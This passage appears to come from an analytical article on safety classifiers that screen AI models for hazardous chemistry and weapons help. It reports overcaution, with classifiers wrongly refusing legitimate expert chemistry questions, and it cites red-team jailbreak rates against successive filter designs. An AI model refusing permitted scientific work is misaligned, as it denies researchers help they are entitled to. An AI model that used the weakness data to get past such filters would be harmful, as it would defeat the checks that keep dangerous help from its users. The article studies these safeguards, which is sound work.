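Expert chemists can face a high false positive rate even when the overall rate is low, as speakers of African-American English can with toxicity classifiers. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of real users' harmless chemistry questions, about nine times the increase on general traffic. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, the general exam, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions.

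When they caught the same share of attacks, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these chemistry questions by mistake. This suggests that some of the errors come from a limited understanding of chemistry, which is a good reason to expect improvement. But better understanding won't help when the right answer depends on who is asking.

### Lower costs in 2026

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the request, because some replies look innocent on their own. This made the system stronger but required more compute, so the team put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it, and finally used a probe as the first stage. In the last version, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. For those requests, the final score weights the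 probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

The table compares the four designs. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Real queries refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
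| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

The final version needs about one-fortieth of the computing power of the single exchange classifier. If the older design still added about 24% to the computing power needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older design's rate was only 0.073% in their own test. Most of the drop must therefore come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds, rules or traffic. The final version also refused slightly more than the two before it.

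The evidence on attacks is encouraging but limited. Testers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 queries, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 28 per million, a range that includes the older design's rate. The test questions and rewards also changed between designs, which makes the two rates harder to compare.

The refusal rate comes from a month in which the classifiers scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. It doesn't show how often they wrongly flagged scientists' requests, because errors on a small group barely change an overall rate. In an earlier test, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues don't report a separate false positive rate for scientists using the final system.

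### Which lessons carry over?

| Lesson from toxicity classifiers | For hazardous technical help | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers can mistake words for harm | Carries over | Filters often refuse legitimate biology that contains alarming terms |
| A low average can hide high error rates for one group | Carries over | Harmless chemistry questions get blocked more often than general traffic |
| Labels depend on who wrote the rules | Carries over | Two biology benchmarks treat similar antidote-like work differently |
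| Ordinary readers can label the data | Weakens | Experts may need more than an hour per item |
| Broad categories such as "toxic" are hard to define | Weakens | Experts can list specific information for a narrow danger |
| Real traffic is better training data than synthetic text | Weakens | Real examples are very rare, and synthetic data has worked well for weapons filters |
| A filter can usually judge one message at a time | Weakens | The harm may depend on the reply or on many messages together |
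| A filter should not flag a whole topic | Reverses in some cases | A temporary block can be worth its cost if a miss could be catastrophic |
| Most flags should be correct | Reverses in some cases | Many false alarms may be acceptable if a miss is far worse |
| A filter should treat all speakers alike | Reverses for verified users | The same answer can be safe for a known researcher and risky for a stranger |
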